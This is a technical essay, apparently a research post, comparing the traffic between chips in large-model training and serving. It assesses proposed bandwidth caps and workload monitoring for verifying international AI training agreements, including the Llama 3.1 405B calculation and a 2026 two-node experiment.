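# How Far Large-Model Serving Traffic Resembles Training Traffic, and What That Means for Verifying AI Agreements

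## What chips send one another when a large model is trained and when it is served

Training sets a large language model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, by running a great deal of text through the model in batches and adjusting the weights after each one. Serving uses the finished weights to answer requests. The largest models do not fit in the memory of one chip, so for both training and serving they are split across many chips, which exchange data the whole time they work.

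If governments ever agree to limit the training of new models, each will want a way to check that the others comply. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give three example verification goals, one of which is to establish that a known set of chips is not carrying out a large training run. An inspector with access to the code and the weights could check this directly, but developers guard both closely. Traffic reveals much less, so a verifier might instead try to tell whether a data center is training a model or serving one by seeing only how much data moves between chips, and when. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic that this can work, and they suggest capping the data that may enter or leave each group of chips at a level high enough for serving but too low for training. They are optimistic because training requires an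 exchange of data between chips that serving does not.

### Chips, nodes and two networks

The chips are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A server, or node, usually holds eight of them, joined by very fast links (Nvidia's are called NVLink) that make up the scale-up network. The slower scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, runs between nodes and racks. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of more than 600 gigabytes per second for scale-up links, with delays of a few hundred nanoseconds, and 25 to 200 gigabytes per second for scale-out links, with delays in the microseconds.

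In newer machines, the scale-up network spans a whole rack. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia racks in which 72 chips share one NVLink network. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the other 71, but only 100 to anything outside the rack. Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest and most frequent exchanges on NVLink, where a meter on the scale-out network can't detect them.

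### One training step

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a number in the model's vocabulary. In a computation called the forward pass, the chips look up a vector for each number and pass it through the model's layers one after another. These vectors are called activations. A typical layer has an attention block, which lets each token's vector draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token.

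In training the right answer is known, so the chips can compute how wrong the prediction was. They then work through the layers in reverse order (the backward pass) and compute a gradient for every weight, which measures how much, and in which direction, the error would change if that weight changed slightly. An update rule called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights, and the next step begins. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on batches of up to 94.4 million tokens per step, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

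To process so many tokens, developers usually run several model copies in parallel. A model copy is one complete set of the weights, spread over as many chips as it takes to hold and run it. Each copy processes its own part of the batch and computes its own gradients. If each copy updated its weights using only those gradients, the copies' weights would diverge, so the copies combine their gradients before the update, a step called gradient synchronization.

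Chips usually combine their gradients with an all-reduce, which sums values held by many chips and gives every chip the total. In a ring all-reduce over $p$ chips, each chip sends $2(p-1)/p$ times the size of the data, which is 1.75 times for eight chips and nearly twice for many. Some training software splits the operation into two steps. Each chip first receives the summed gradients for one slice of the weights and updates that slice, and then all the chips collect the updated slices from one another. Bonato and colleagues say this variant runs layer by layer during the backward pass. In a training step they recorded with Llama 8B, a fairly small model, each chip took part in 202 such group operations, of which only 15 were distinct in kind or size.

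### One served request

A request starts with prefill. The chips run all the prompt's tokens through the model at once, much as in the forward pass of a training step, and produce the first token of the answer. The next stage is decode, where each further token needs its own forward pass because it depends on the one before. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) notes that arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, whereas memory speed limits decode.

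Attention for a new token needs two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. Serving software stores these vectors in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them each time. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate chips, so the cache has to cross a network from the prefill chips to the decode chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a deployment of this kind.

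Serving has no backward pass, so it produces no gradients and doesn't update the weights. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) lists what training and serving each keep in memory, and only training keeps gradients and optimizer data. Because of these and the saved activations, training all of a model's weights often takes six to eight times as much memory as serving the model.

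### Four ways to divide the work

*Data parallelism* is the arrangement with several model copies: same weights, different data. In training it costs one synchronization of all the gradients per step. In serving, the copies answer different users and have no data to exchange with one another. (The term also turns up inside a single serving system. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe "data-parallel attention", where each chip handles the attention of its own requests while all the chips share one set of experts. No gradients are involved there either.)

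*Tensor parallelism* divides every layer across chips. Each chip holds a slice of the layer's weight matrices and computes a partial result, and an all-reduce sums these results. In a forward pass, this happens once after the attention block and once after the feed-forward block. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, count four all-reduces per layer in training, two forward and two backward. The count rises to six if the chips save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them. Each all-reduce carries $2bsh$ bytes for $b$ sequences of $s$ tokens, with each token represented by a vector of $h$ two-byte values.

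For serving, *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the same $2bsh$ for prefill. Decode processes only one new token per request at a time, so the $s$ drops out, leaving $2bh$. With vectors of 7,168 values and a single prompt of 4,096 tokens, each all-reduce carries 59 megabytes in prefill and 14 kilobytes in decode. But decode performs many more of them. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) reports 127 times as many operations in decode as in prefill for a 128-token answer, as expected if prefill produces the first token and decode the other 127. Because the chips mostly have to wait for each all-reduce, tensor parallelism works best inside one node, as *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) points out.

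*Pipeline parallelism* gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers. Each group sends its activations directly, chip to chip, to the next group, once for each portion of the batch. In training, gradients with respect to those activations travel back along the same path. Serving uses only the forward direction. The traffic is light because vectors cross between groups only at the few places where the model is split, so it suits the slower network.

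*Expert parallelism* is used for mixture-of-experts models, in which a set of smaller networks called experts replaces the feed-forward block and a router picks a few experts for each token. The experts are spread over many chips, so each token's vector must travel to the chips that hold its experts (dispatch), and the results must travel back (combine). Dispatch and combine are each an all-to-all, an exchange in which every chip may send different data to every other chip. Serving needs two all-to-alls per expert layer, while training needs four, or six with recomputation. Li, Liu and colleagues measured the four in a model of 1.3 billion parameters and found that they shared one pattern of how much data each chip sends to each other chip, either repeated or with senders and receivers swapped. The pattern recurs in the backward pass because data goes to the same experts again.

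Expert parallelism is the main reason serving can no longer be assumed to run on a single server. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving*, mention a 96-chip serving setup in which communication took up to 59% of the running time. They add that serving tends to spread the experts over more chips than training does, with smaller batches, so more of its traffic runs between nodes. To a verifier, a busy scale-out network could therefore be a sign of serving rather than training.

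### How large the messages are

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, gives formulas for the size of activations and gradients. The activations of a batch take up (sequences × tokens per sequence × vector length × bytes per value), so they grow with the amount of text. The gradients take up (number of weights × bytes per value), regardless of the text.

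One example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model trained on those batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. It has 1.6 trillion weights, vectors of 7,168 values, and 61 layers with 384 routed experts each. The router picks six experts per token.

| What travels | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A token's identifier | 17 bits | about 2 bytes |
| One activation vector | 7,168 values × 2 bytes | 14,336 bytes |
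| One token to its experts and back, one layer | 6 experts × 7,168 values × 3 bytes | up to 129,024 bytes |
| The same over the whole forward pass | × 61 layers | up to 7.9 megabytes |
| The gradients of the whole model | 1.6 trillion × 2 bytes | 3.2 terabytes |

Seventeen bits are enough to identify a token because they allow 131,072 values, and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. (*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives 129,280 for the preceding model, whose tokenizer the new one extends.) In the expert exchange, each value takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, for a total of three. The expert figures are upper bounds, since a vector need not travel to an expert on its own chip and can be sent just once to two experts that share a chip. The 3.2 terabytes figure assumes two bytes per gradient, the precision at which DeepSeek synchronizes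 the experts' gradients. It should be close for the whole model, because the published dimensions imply that the routed experts hold about 97% of the weights.

A user sends text to a model copy, at about 2 bytes per token. In each training step, a copy must send 3.2 terabytes to the other copies, equal in size to 223 million activation vectors, and receive the same amount. Scher and Thiergart's optimism comes from the gap between these two ends of the table.

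The comparison makes gradient traffic look somewhat larger than it is, because gradients are sent once per step and a step covers millions of tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that 16 copies share a batch of 94.4 million tokens. Each copy processes 5.9 million tokens and then sends its 3.2 terabytes of gradients, or about 540 kilobytes per token. Each token also causes up to 7.9 megabytes of expert traffic within the copy on the forward pass and roughly as much again on the backward pass. On these figures, the chips in a copy send one another almost thirty times as much data as the copy sends out. The two amounts would be equal only if about 460 copies shared the batch.

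Measurements on models without experts show a similar pattern. In training runs of GPT models with 39 to 145 billion parameters, Li, Liu and colleagues found that tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of the traffic. Most of their runs had only two model copies. Dividing the same batch among more copies would raise the gradients' share of traffic, because each copy would process fewer tokens between synchronizations, but that share would have to rise a long way before gradients made up most of the traffic.

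### Inside a copy and between copies

Only training requires gradient synchronization between model copies. The traffic inside one copy (the all-reduces of tensor parallelism, the transfers between pipeline stages, and the all-to-alls between experts) occurs in both training and serving, and it can make up nearly all the data the chips send. Where the verifier measures therefore matters a great deal. A meter on every chip would mostly record the kinds of exchange that training and serving share, while a meter at the edge of a whole copy would record terabytes of gradients during training and a small amount of text during serving.

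Message size separates training from decode more clearly than it separates training from prefill. Huang and colleagues linked Apple desktop computers with several cables in parallel and found that the extra cables helped with the large gradient messages of training, but not with the 8 to 16 kibibytes that a tensor-parallel model exchanges for one token in serving. They conclude that the technique suits training traffic and not serving traffic, but their serving case is decode. By Jiang and colleagues' formula, an all-reduce in prefill can carry tens of megabytes, which is well within the range where the extra cables helped.

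Traffic between copies of a model does not perfectly separate training from serving either. A training run small enough to need only one copy has no other copy to synchronize with. When separate groups of chips handle prefill and decode, each group may well hold a complete copy of the weights, so serving sends the KV cache from one copy to another. For serving, a more useful unit than the copy is often the serving unit, meaning all the chips that must exchange data with one another to answer requests, however many copies of the weights they hold.

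Reinforcement learning combines training and serving in one job. Developers use it to teach models to reason. The model writes answers, other models or programs score them, and a training stage adjusts the weights based on the scores. *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a system for planning such runs, treats the writing stage as prefill and decode, as in ordinary serving. The writing stage can run on its own chips, which then never take part in gradient synchronization but still need the new weights after every training step, or a few steps later if the developer allows it. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at two bytes per weight, each delivery is 3.2 terabytes.

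## The proposal to cap bandwidth between groups of 128 chips

The cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest builds on earlier proposals for policing AI training through its hardware. All of these are based on the assumption that serving needs less communication than training. Some apply it to single chips, others to servers or larger groups, and for large models, whether the assumption is true depends on that choice.

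### From a footnote to a physical switch

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a way to verify rules on large training runs. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check a sample of chips to see whether the snapshots match the records. None of this involves measuring traffic. Shavit mentions communication only when listing the scheme's limits. Once somebody has trained a model, other people can copy the weights and run them on consumer graphics cards, because serving needs "far lower inter-chip communication bandwidth" than training. Shavit gives no figure. The claim is reasonable for a model that fits on one or two cards, which exchange little data, but we can't infer from it how much bandwidth serving needs when a model is spread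 across dozens of chips.

Shavit wanted to exempt some chips for teaching and small research projects from monitoring. In a footnote, Shavit suggested limiting the connections between those chips so that nobody could use them for large-scale training, but left open how an inspector would confirm the connections afterwards.

A year later, in *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) asked what cloud companies could tell a regulator without looking at their customers' code or data. It seems they could tell it quite a lot, because they already record how much bandwidth their servers use between them, to detect faults, and meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, sometimes to bill for it. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to stand out because it would use tens of thousands of chips steadily, produce characteristic patterns of traffic within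 and between servers, and send little traffic to the Internet. In their table of observable signs, they note that large training runs need high bandwidth between servers.

The proposal's assumptions about serving are mostly implicit. High bandwidth between servers can be a sign of training only if serving uses less of it or uses it in a recognizably different pattern. The table entry has no figure for serving, so a reader can't tell which of the two the proposal assumes.

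By then, the US government had included a bandwidth threshold in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report any cluster that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s). The threshold was used to identify clusters capable of frontier training, and the order did not restrict anyone's network.

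Also in 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed building a restriction into the chips themselves. As Scher and Thiergart describe this "fixed set", a manufacturer gives each chip fast links to a small number of particular other chips, for example 128, and to no others. Such chips would be poorly suited to large training runs, which need fast links among thousands of chips. The argument is about training, and it assumes only that a model can be served well on the chips of one set. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a fixed set would take three to five years because it requires replacing hardware. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggested encrypting the links between chips, which would let a regulator verify how many chips are connected and, if the rules called for it, limit the number.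 This proposal also starts from the bandwidth that training needs.

Scher and Thiergart wanted to get the effect of a fixed set using chips that data centers already own. In their proposal, the operator arranges the chips in pods, with fast links inside each pod and a single restricted connection to everything outside. A physical switch sets that connection either to a normal speed, such as 400 Gb/s, or to a very low one, such as 1 megabit per second (Mb/s). Inspectors check the switch on random visits and watch it through cameras, but they never see the code, the weights or the data. They would also have to make sure that the switch controls the only way out. In case someone has hidden a wireless link inside a pod, Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They think the system could be ready in under two years.

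The operator of such a pod has to prove only that the pod can't be taking part in a large training run, not what it is doing. Most other verification methods require the operator to declare each workload and then show that the declaration is true and complete, which is much harder.

Scher and Thiergart's assumption about serving is the most precise of the group. They assume that each pod holds a whole copy of the model, so only prompt and answer tokens must enter or leave the pod during serving.

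### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

To choose a cap, Scher and Thiergart estimated both kinds of traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model with 405 billion weights. They set the pod size at 128 Nvidia H100 chips because one copy of the model occupied that many chips during most of training. They also guessed that serving becomes more efficient as the group of chips grows, up to perhaps 128.

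| Quantity for one pod | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients per training step | 405 billion weights × 2 bytes | about 812 GB each way |
| Bandwidth needed for training | 812 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds | 131 GB/s each way |
| Prompt tokens per second in serving | 5,000 on 16 chips, scaled up to 128 chips | 40,000 |
| Bandwidth needed for prompts | 40,000 tokens × 17 bits | 85 KB/s in |
| Bandwidth needed for answers | 1,000 tokens on 16 chips, scaled up in the same way, × 17 bits | 17 KB/s out |
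| Training compared with serving | 131 GB/s ÷ 85 KB/s | about 1.5 million |

(The exact product in the first row is 810 GB. Nothing depends on the difference.)

They tried to make the gap look as small as they reasonably could. For training, they assumed that each pod sends its gradients to a central server once per step and receives the average once. In a ring all-reduce, each pod would send nearly twice as much. For serving, they assumed a pod that does almost only prefill, because the chips process prompts about five times as fast as they generate answers. As a check, they calculated how fast a pod takes in text during training. Each pod processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, which at 17 bits per token comes to 45 KB/s, the same order of magnitude as the serving estimate.

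Spread over 128 chips, the 131 GB/s is only about 1 GB/s per chip, or 2% of what a 400 Gb/s link can carry. This agrees with the earlier finding that gradients can be a small part of the data that chips send during training. The ratio of 1.5 million appears only in traffic that crosses the edge of the pod, which excludes the heavy exchanges inside a model copy.

Newer training methods exchange less data, which narrows the gap between training and serving traffic. To account for this, Scher and Thiergart lowered their figure for training 10,000-fold, to 13.1 MB/s. They then chose a cap about a hundred times lower still, at 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction. The cap is only about one and a half times their 85 KB/s estimate for serving, because they used nearly all of the original gap as a safety margin against training.

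Under the cap, sending one full set of gradients would take 75 days instead of a few seconds. But loading the model into the pod would also take 75 days, because the model has one gradient for each weight, stored at the same precision. To allow loading, Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the switch perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the whole model would pass through in about 16 seconds. They leave the rules for these openings to future work.

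They also considered pipeline parallelism, in which each pod would hold some of the layers of one very large model and pass activations to the next pod. Activations are much smaller than gradients, so this is a harder test of the cap. With narrow vectors of 5,000 values at two bytes each, 125 KB/s lets through 12.5 tokens per second, while Llama's training processed about 2.6 million. Even if compression made the activations a hundred times smaller, the pods would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

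The same arithmetic applies to serving, although Scher and Thiergart don't spell it out for Llama. Its vectors have 16,384 values, or 32,768 bytes, so if an operator split the model between two pods, fewer than four tokens per second could pass between them. A cap this low stops operators from serving a model across pods, just as it stops them from training one across pods. All or nearly all of the work of answering a request has to happen inside one pod.

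The cap doesn't prevent training inside one pod. A full training step for Llama covered about 16 million tokens and used roughly 120 pods, so a single pod would need about ten years to do what the whole cluster did in a month. Scher and Thiergart accept this. They want the cap to make a large training run too slow to be worth attempting, and they don't claim that it makes one impossible.

### Between pods and between nodes

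The claim behind this proposal is that serving needs little bandwidth between pods. A pod of 128 H100 chips usually consists of 16 servers with eight chips each, and the cap doesn't limit how much data those 16 servers exchange with each other. Scher and Thiergart's table of verification methods lists the cap under "network bandwidth between servers", which makes it easy to misread the claim as covering all traffic between servers.

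For large models the claim about nodes is false, and their own example is enough to show it. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit in the memory of a server with eight H100 chips, as they point out when they discuss limits on serving. The throughput in their calculation comes from 16 chips, which is two servers. Suppose the first server holds the first half of the layers and the second server the rest. Every token's activation vector then has to cross from one to the other:

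- activations between the two servers: 5,000 tokens per second × 32,768 bytes = 164 MB/s
- prompts from users: 5,000 tokens per second × 17 bits = about 11 KB/s

The connection between the servers carries about 15,000 times as much data as the users send, and about 1,300 times as much as the cap would allow. Even so, this way of splitting the model, in which data crosses between the servers once per token, sends less data than tensor or expert parallelism across the two servers, which would require exchanges at every layer.

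So if an inspector enforced the 1 Mb/s limit at every node, neither Llama at this precision nor any other model too large for one server could be served at a useful speed. An inspector who only measured traffic between nodes would see a busy network during both training and serving. Scher and Thiergart themselves note that traffic inside a pod "may not be a useful differentiator", because both training and serving benefit from splitting a model over nearby chips.

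They mention one speculative exception. Serving has no backward pass, so an operator could divide a model by layers and install a network that lets data flow only from earlier layers to later ones. This would need custom equipment, and they don't know how easy it would be to fool. Decode also complicates the scheme, because each token the last layers produce must return to the first layers before the model can compute the next one. The return path could be extremely narrow, since a token's ID takes only about two bytes. Expert parallelism fits the scheme worse, because the chips that hold the experts must send full vectors back. A one-way network could therefore run only between groups of layers, with ordinary two-way links inside each group.

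*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), which compares data centers in orbit with data centers on the ground, also supports the claim about pods. In its example, eight copies of a trillion-parameter model serving interactive users would need only a handful of racks, whereas the training example uses 8,000. The near-term goal for serving in orbit is to keep all the work on one satellite, which corresponds to one rack. If that is feasible, very little besides text has to leave the rack. This is compatible with heavy traffic inside the rack, and a design that relies on keeping the work in one place suggests that there is some.

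On nodes, *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, disagrees with Shavit's remark about consumer cards. Serving the largest models, especially mixture-of-experts models, has historically required closely connected clusters with high-bandwidth links. The survey treats such clusters as a sign that outsiders could use to detect serving at that scale. High bandwidth between servers would then be evidence that a large model is being trained or used.

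The number 128 is specific to one training run on one kind of chip, where it was the size of one model copy. The claim about pods holds as long as the pod is at least as large as the serving unit, the group of chips that answer a request together. The size of that unit depends on the model, the chips, and how the operator divides the work. To apply the cap to a different model, an inspector would first have to find out this size, which the operator may regard as a trade secret.

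### How much the serving estimate can bear

Scher and Thiergart present their limits as an illustration and say that proper ones would require long discussions with AI developers. The weakest number is the 5,000 tokens per second, which comes from 16 chips and which they multiplied by eight to get a figure for 128. But throughput per chip probably changes with the size of the group, which they call a major source of error. They could do little about this in 2024 because hardly any data on large serving clusters were public.

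The cap is only one and a half times the estimate, so a factor-of-two error decides whether ordinary serving fits under it. The same error would have been negligible at the start of the calculation, when the gap was 1.5 million. At 17 bits per token, the cap allows about 59,000 tokens per second, or 460 per chip.

The proposal's own check against training suggests that a well-run pod could take in text faster than the cap allows. During training, a pod took in 45 KB/s of text while doing both forward and backward passes. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a pod that did only forward passes, at the same efficiency, would process about three times as much text, or 135 KB/s, which is slightly above the cap. Prefill is close to a forward-only workload. The bandwidth needed also depends on the format of the prompts. English text has about four characters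 per token, so an operator who sent prompts as plain text, at one byte per character, would need 160 KB/s for the 40,000 tokens per second in the original estimate.

Compression, however, would make the cap less restrictive. Scher and Thiergart think that tokens could be compressed to less than one bit each, and they deliberately left this out of the calculation. At one bit per token, the cap would let in a million tokens per second. A text service could therefore probably operate under some cap of this kind if the operator compressed its traffic. Without compression, 1 Mb/s looks tight even for the model the cap was designed around, and Llama's figures can't show how it would suit newer serving systems.

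They expected operators to get more tokens out of each chip, for example by storing the weights at lower precision. They proposed making the pods smaller, so that each would again produce a small amount of text. This may have been sensible for Llama, but it is awkward for mixture-of-experts models. Operators spread the experts over many chips partly to raise throughput, as in the 96-chip setup that Choi and colleagues mention. If such a pod were cut in half, each half could reach the other half's experts only over the capped links. The operator would have to fit all the experts onto fewer chips and might lose the efficiency that made the smaller pod necessary.

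Images and video are a more obvious problem, because a single one-megabyte image would occupy an entire 128-chip pod's connection for eight seconds. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to handle this. One option is to limit most pods to text and oversee the few others more closely. Another is to apply the limits only to what a pod sends out, so that a model could take images as input but not produce them. They also consider compressing the files on one side of the connection and restoring them on the other, which they expect to be difficult. They acknowledge that image generation may have to be blocked altogether, and that this would be costly.

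Their last worry has become more pressing since they wrote. They imagined that developers might someday use most of their training compute to have models generate high-quality text, and only a little to adjust weights. A cap designed not to slow serving would not slow this text generation either. Reinforcement learning already divides training this way, with a separate stage for generating text. The cap would still slow the delivery of new weights to the pods that generate the text. But the premise that training consists mainly of exchanging gradients is weaker for reinforcement learning than it was for Llama's pre-training.

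### Signatures that change over time

Besides a cap, the other way to use the difference in traffic is to measure the traffic, along with things like power draw, and infer from its pattern what the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that such patterns depend on the model's architecture and the training algorithm, and that anyone classifying workloads would have to keep up as both change.

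*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, rates workload classification as usable today when a cloud company's customers cooperate. When they don't, it still needs engineering work, and nobody has tested it systematically. Accuracy also falls when a training run is spread over several providers. Even with cooperative customers, classification would become harder if training and serving came to produce similar traffic, since an honest operator's serving cluster could then look like a training cluster.

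*Beyond Training* predicts that serving frontier models will come to look like routine serving. One reason it gives is that mixture-of-experts models use only a few experts per token and so need less bandwidth per request. This seems doubtful as a general claim about networks. Using fewer experts reduces the arithmetic for each token, but the chips that hold the experts must still exchange data, and in the 96-chip setup this exchange was a large part of the work. The paper's other reason is the growth of services such as Petals, which split one request over machines in different places, run by people who need not trust one another. Those services send activations over ordinary Internet connections, so they are a small exception to the rule that only tokens leave the group of chips that answers a request.

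Convergence between training and serving would be a more serious problem for classifiers than for the cap. If the two looked identical inside a pod, a classifier that depends on traffic between chips could not tell them apart. The cap does not rely on that traffic, but a change in how much bandwidth training or serving needs between pods would undermine it. Scher and Thiergart consider the case in which training comes to need less bandwidth between pods than serving does, and say that the limits would then stop working. They give less attention to the possibility that serving comes to need more bandwidth between pods, which would happen if a serving unit outgrew 128 chips or a KV cache had to move from a prefill pod to a decode pod.

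Some researchers have moved the boundary from the group of chips to the whole data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) groups Scher and Thiergart's cap with two other proposals that work on the network instead of on the chip, Baker and colleagues' network taps and Harack and colleagues' "digital perimeters", which commit an operator to a record of its cluster's traffic. The paper's own design places a device on the link between a data center and the outside world. A training run that stays inside the building sends no gradients over that link, so the amount of traffic there can't reveal it. The device therefore has to capture the traffic itself, for both sides to verify later, instead of capping bandwidth. Others have kept the cap but changed the size of the group, as in a two-node experiment and a rack-sized design from 2026.

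## A two-node experiment and a rack-sized design from 2026

Scher and Thiergart calculated their cap from published figures for one model. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a limit of this kind on real machines in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They trained small models across two servers, served others, and recorded how much data passed between the servers. Scher supervised the project.

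### Training and serving on four chips

Each node had two Nvidia A100 chips, each with 80 GB of memory. A single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link (12.5 GB/s in each direction) connected the nodes. Inside a node, the two chips exchanged data at about 32 GB/s over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. A100s in production training clusters usually have NVLink, which is about twenty times faster.

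For training, Sarbakysh and Moskvin fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 3.7B. Both runs used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores only a share of the weights and collects the rest from the other chips as needed, so the link carried weights as well as gradients.

| Workload | Where it ran | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 3.7B | four chips on two nodes | 2–3 GB/s |
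| Text from Llama 2 70B | two chips on one node | about 10 KB/s |
| Images from Stable Diffusion XL, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | one or two chips | peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Five-second videos from Wan2.2 | one or two chips | less than for images |

(In another of their charts, training averages only about 1 GB/s. That is still 100,000 times the traffic for text.)

The image test ran at one request every two seconds, so 700 KB/s is 1.4 MB per image, which is plausible for a losslessly compressed image of that size. Videos caused less traffic because each one takes much longer to compute.

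Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s between nodes. Training exceeded this limit by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 3,000, while all three kinds of serving stayed below it. Image generation came close enough that a node making the same images twice as fast would have exceeded it.

They also set an alert for any node that transfers more than 2 GB in an hour. This rule is stricter than the 1 MB/s limit because it allows an average of only 0.56 MB/s. An hour of image generation at 700 KB/s transfers 2.5 GB, which would set off the alert without exceeding the 1 MB/s limit.

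Loading a model broke the limit too. At two bytes per weight, Llama 2 70B is 140 GB and would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, averaging traffic over a longer period, or loading weights through a server the verifier trusts.

### Why training appeared as a flat line

A network card keeps a running count of the bytes it has sent and received. The monitoring software in the experiment read this count every 15 seconds. The difference between consecutive readings, divided by 15, gives the average rate but doesn't show how the rate varied within those 15 seconds.

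In training, a lot happens in that time. *HyGra* (2026), which describes a simulator for training networks, reports that the bandwidth used between nodes alternates regularly between bursts and steadier phases. One way to measure such burstiness is the peak-to-mean ratio for a chosen interval $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{PtM}(\tau)=\frac{\max_t\,[A(t+\tau)-A(t)]}{\bar{\lambda}\,\tau}$$

Here $A(t)$ is the number of bytes sent up to time $t$, and $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average rate over the whole recording. The ratio compares the busiest interval of length $\tau$ with an average one. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) reports ratios above 60, for intervals as long as 5 milliseconds, in ResNet-50 training over 100 Gb/s links. ResNet-50 is an old image-recognition network with only 25 million weights, so its ratios are weak evidence about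 language models. In the two-node experiment, the ratio can't have been much above 12, because the link had a capacity of 12.5 GB/s and carried about 1 GB/s or more on average.

Suppose the link runs at its full 12.5 GB/s for a fifth of every second and is idle for the rest. Each 15-second reading then covers 15 bursts, or 37.5 GB, and gives an average of 2.5 GB/s. Every reading is the same, so the graph shows a flat line, just as it would for a steady stream of 2.5 GB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin explain their own flat lines this way. They decided against a monitor with millisecond precision because building one would probably be a project of its own.

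Serving bursts also look smaller when averaged over 15 seconds. At full speed, a 1.4 MB image crosses the link in about a tenth of a millisecond, but if nothing else crosses in the same 15 seconds, it appears as 93 KB/s.

None of this matters much for a limit on volume, since averaging preserves the total. But it does mean that the experiment can't show whether training and serving differ in rhythm, and that a limit in megabytes per second is incomplete until someone specifies the averaging interval. A limit of 1 MB/s averaged over 15 seconds lets the image through at once, while the same limit enforced every millisecond would make it take 1.4 seconds.

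### Serving that never left the node

The gap of 100,000 depends heavily on where the models ran. Llama 2 70B just fits in one node's 160 GB of memory, so its layers exchanged all their data within that node. Presumably only requests, answers and some background traffic crossed to the other node. The image and video models also fit on one or two chips.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a mixture-of-experts language model but didn't serve one, so their experiment did not measure the transfer of a KV cache from a prefill node to a decode node. It also did not measure expert parallelism across nodes, which sends tokens to the experts, because they trained with fully sharded data parallelism, which brings the experts' weights to the tokens.

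How different could the result have been with the same model and the same users? In one test, the text service received a request every two seconds and answered with about 500 words, which is roughly 330 tokens per second. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 values, or 16,384 bytes. If the model had been split between the two nodes, the answers alone would have caused this much traffic in each direction that the split uses:

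- with half of the layers on each node: 330 × 16,384 bytes = 5.4 MB/s
- with tensor parallelism over all four chips: 330 × 160 all-reduces × 24,576 bytes = 1.3 GB/s

(The 24,576 bytes are 1.5 times the vector, which is what each chip sends in a ring all-reduce over four chips. One chip on each node would send its share to the other node.)

The first arrangement exceeds the proposed limit by a factor of five, and the second produces about as much traffic as training did. The calculation shows how much of the measured gap comes from the choice of a small model, although no sensible operator would use tensor parallelism over Ethernet for a model that fits in one server. The experiment supports the claim that little data needs to leave a group of chips that holds everything needed to answer a request, but it provides no evidence about traffic between the nodes of a larger serving system.

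Sarbakysh and Moskvin list the small models and the four chips among their limitations, and note that production systems often spread serving over dozens of chips on many nodes and combine several kinds of parallelism. They write that production serving "could look different at frontier labs and could have a larger traffic footprint". They say the next step in reducing the uncertainty is to search for real serving or training workloads that break the assumption.

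For a larger system serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, they assume up to 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token. A serving node of 72 chips then needs up to 1.4 MB/s, which exceeds both the 1 MB/s limit they propose and the top of the range they recommend as a default for other operators, 10 Mb/s (1.25 MB/s). They say their thresholds are specific to their own setup and that an operator with unusual needs could negotiate a higher one. But 72-chip racks are standard products, and an operator shouldn't need an exception to run one at full speed.

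They chose the limit partly by looking at their graphs, and would prefer a way to calculate it without running every workload first.

### A limit calculated for one rack

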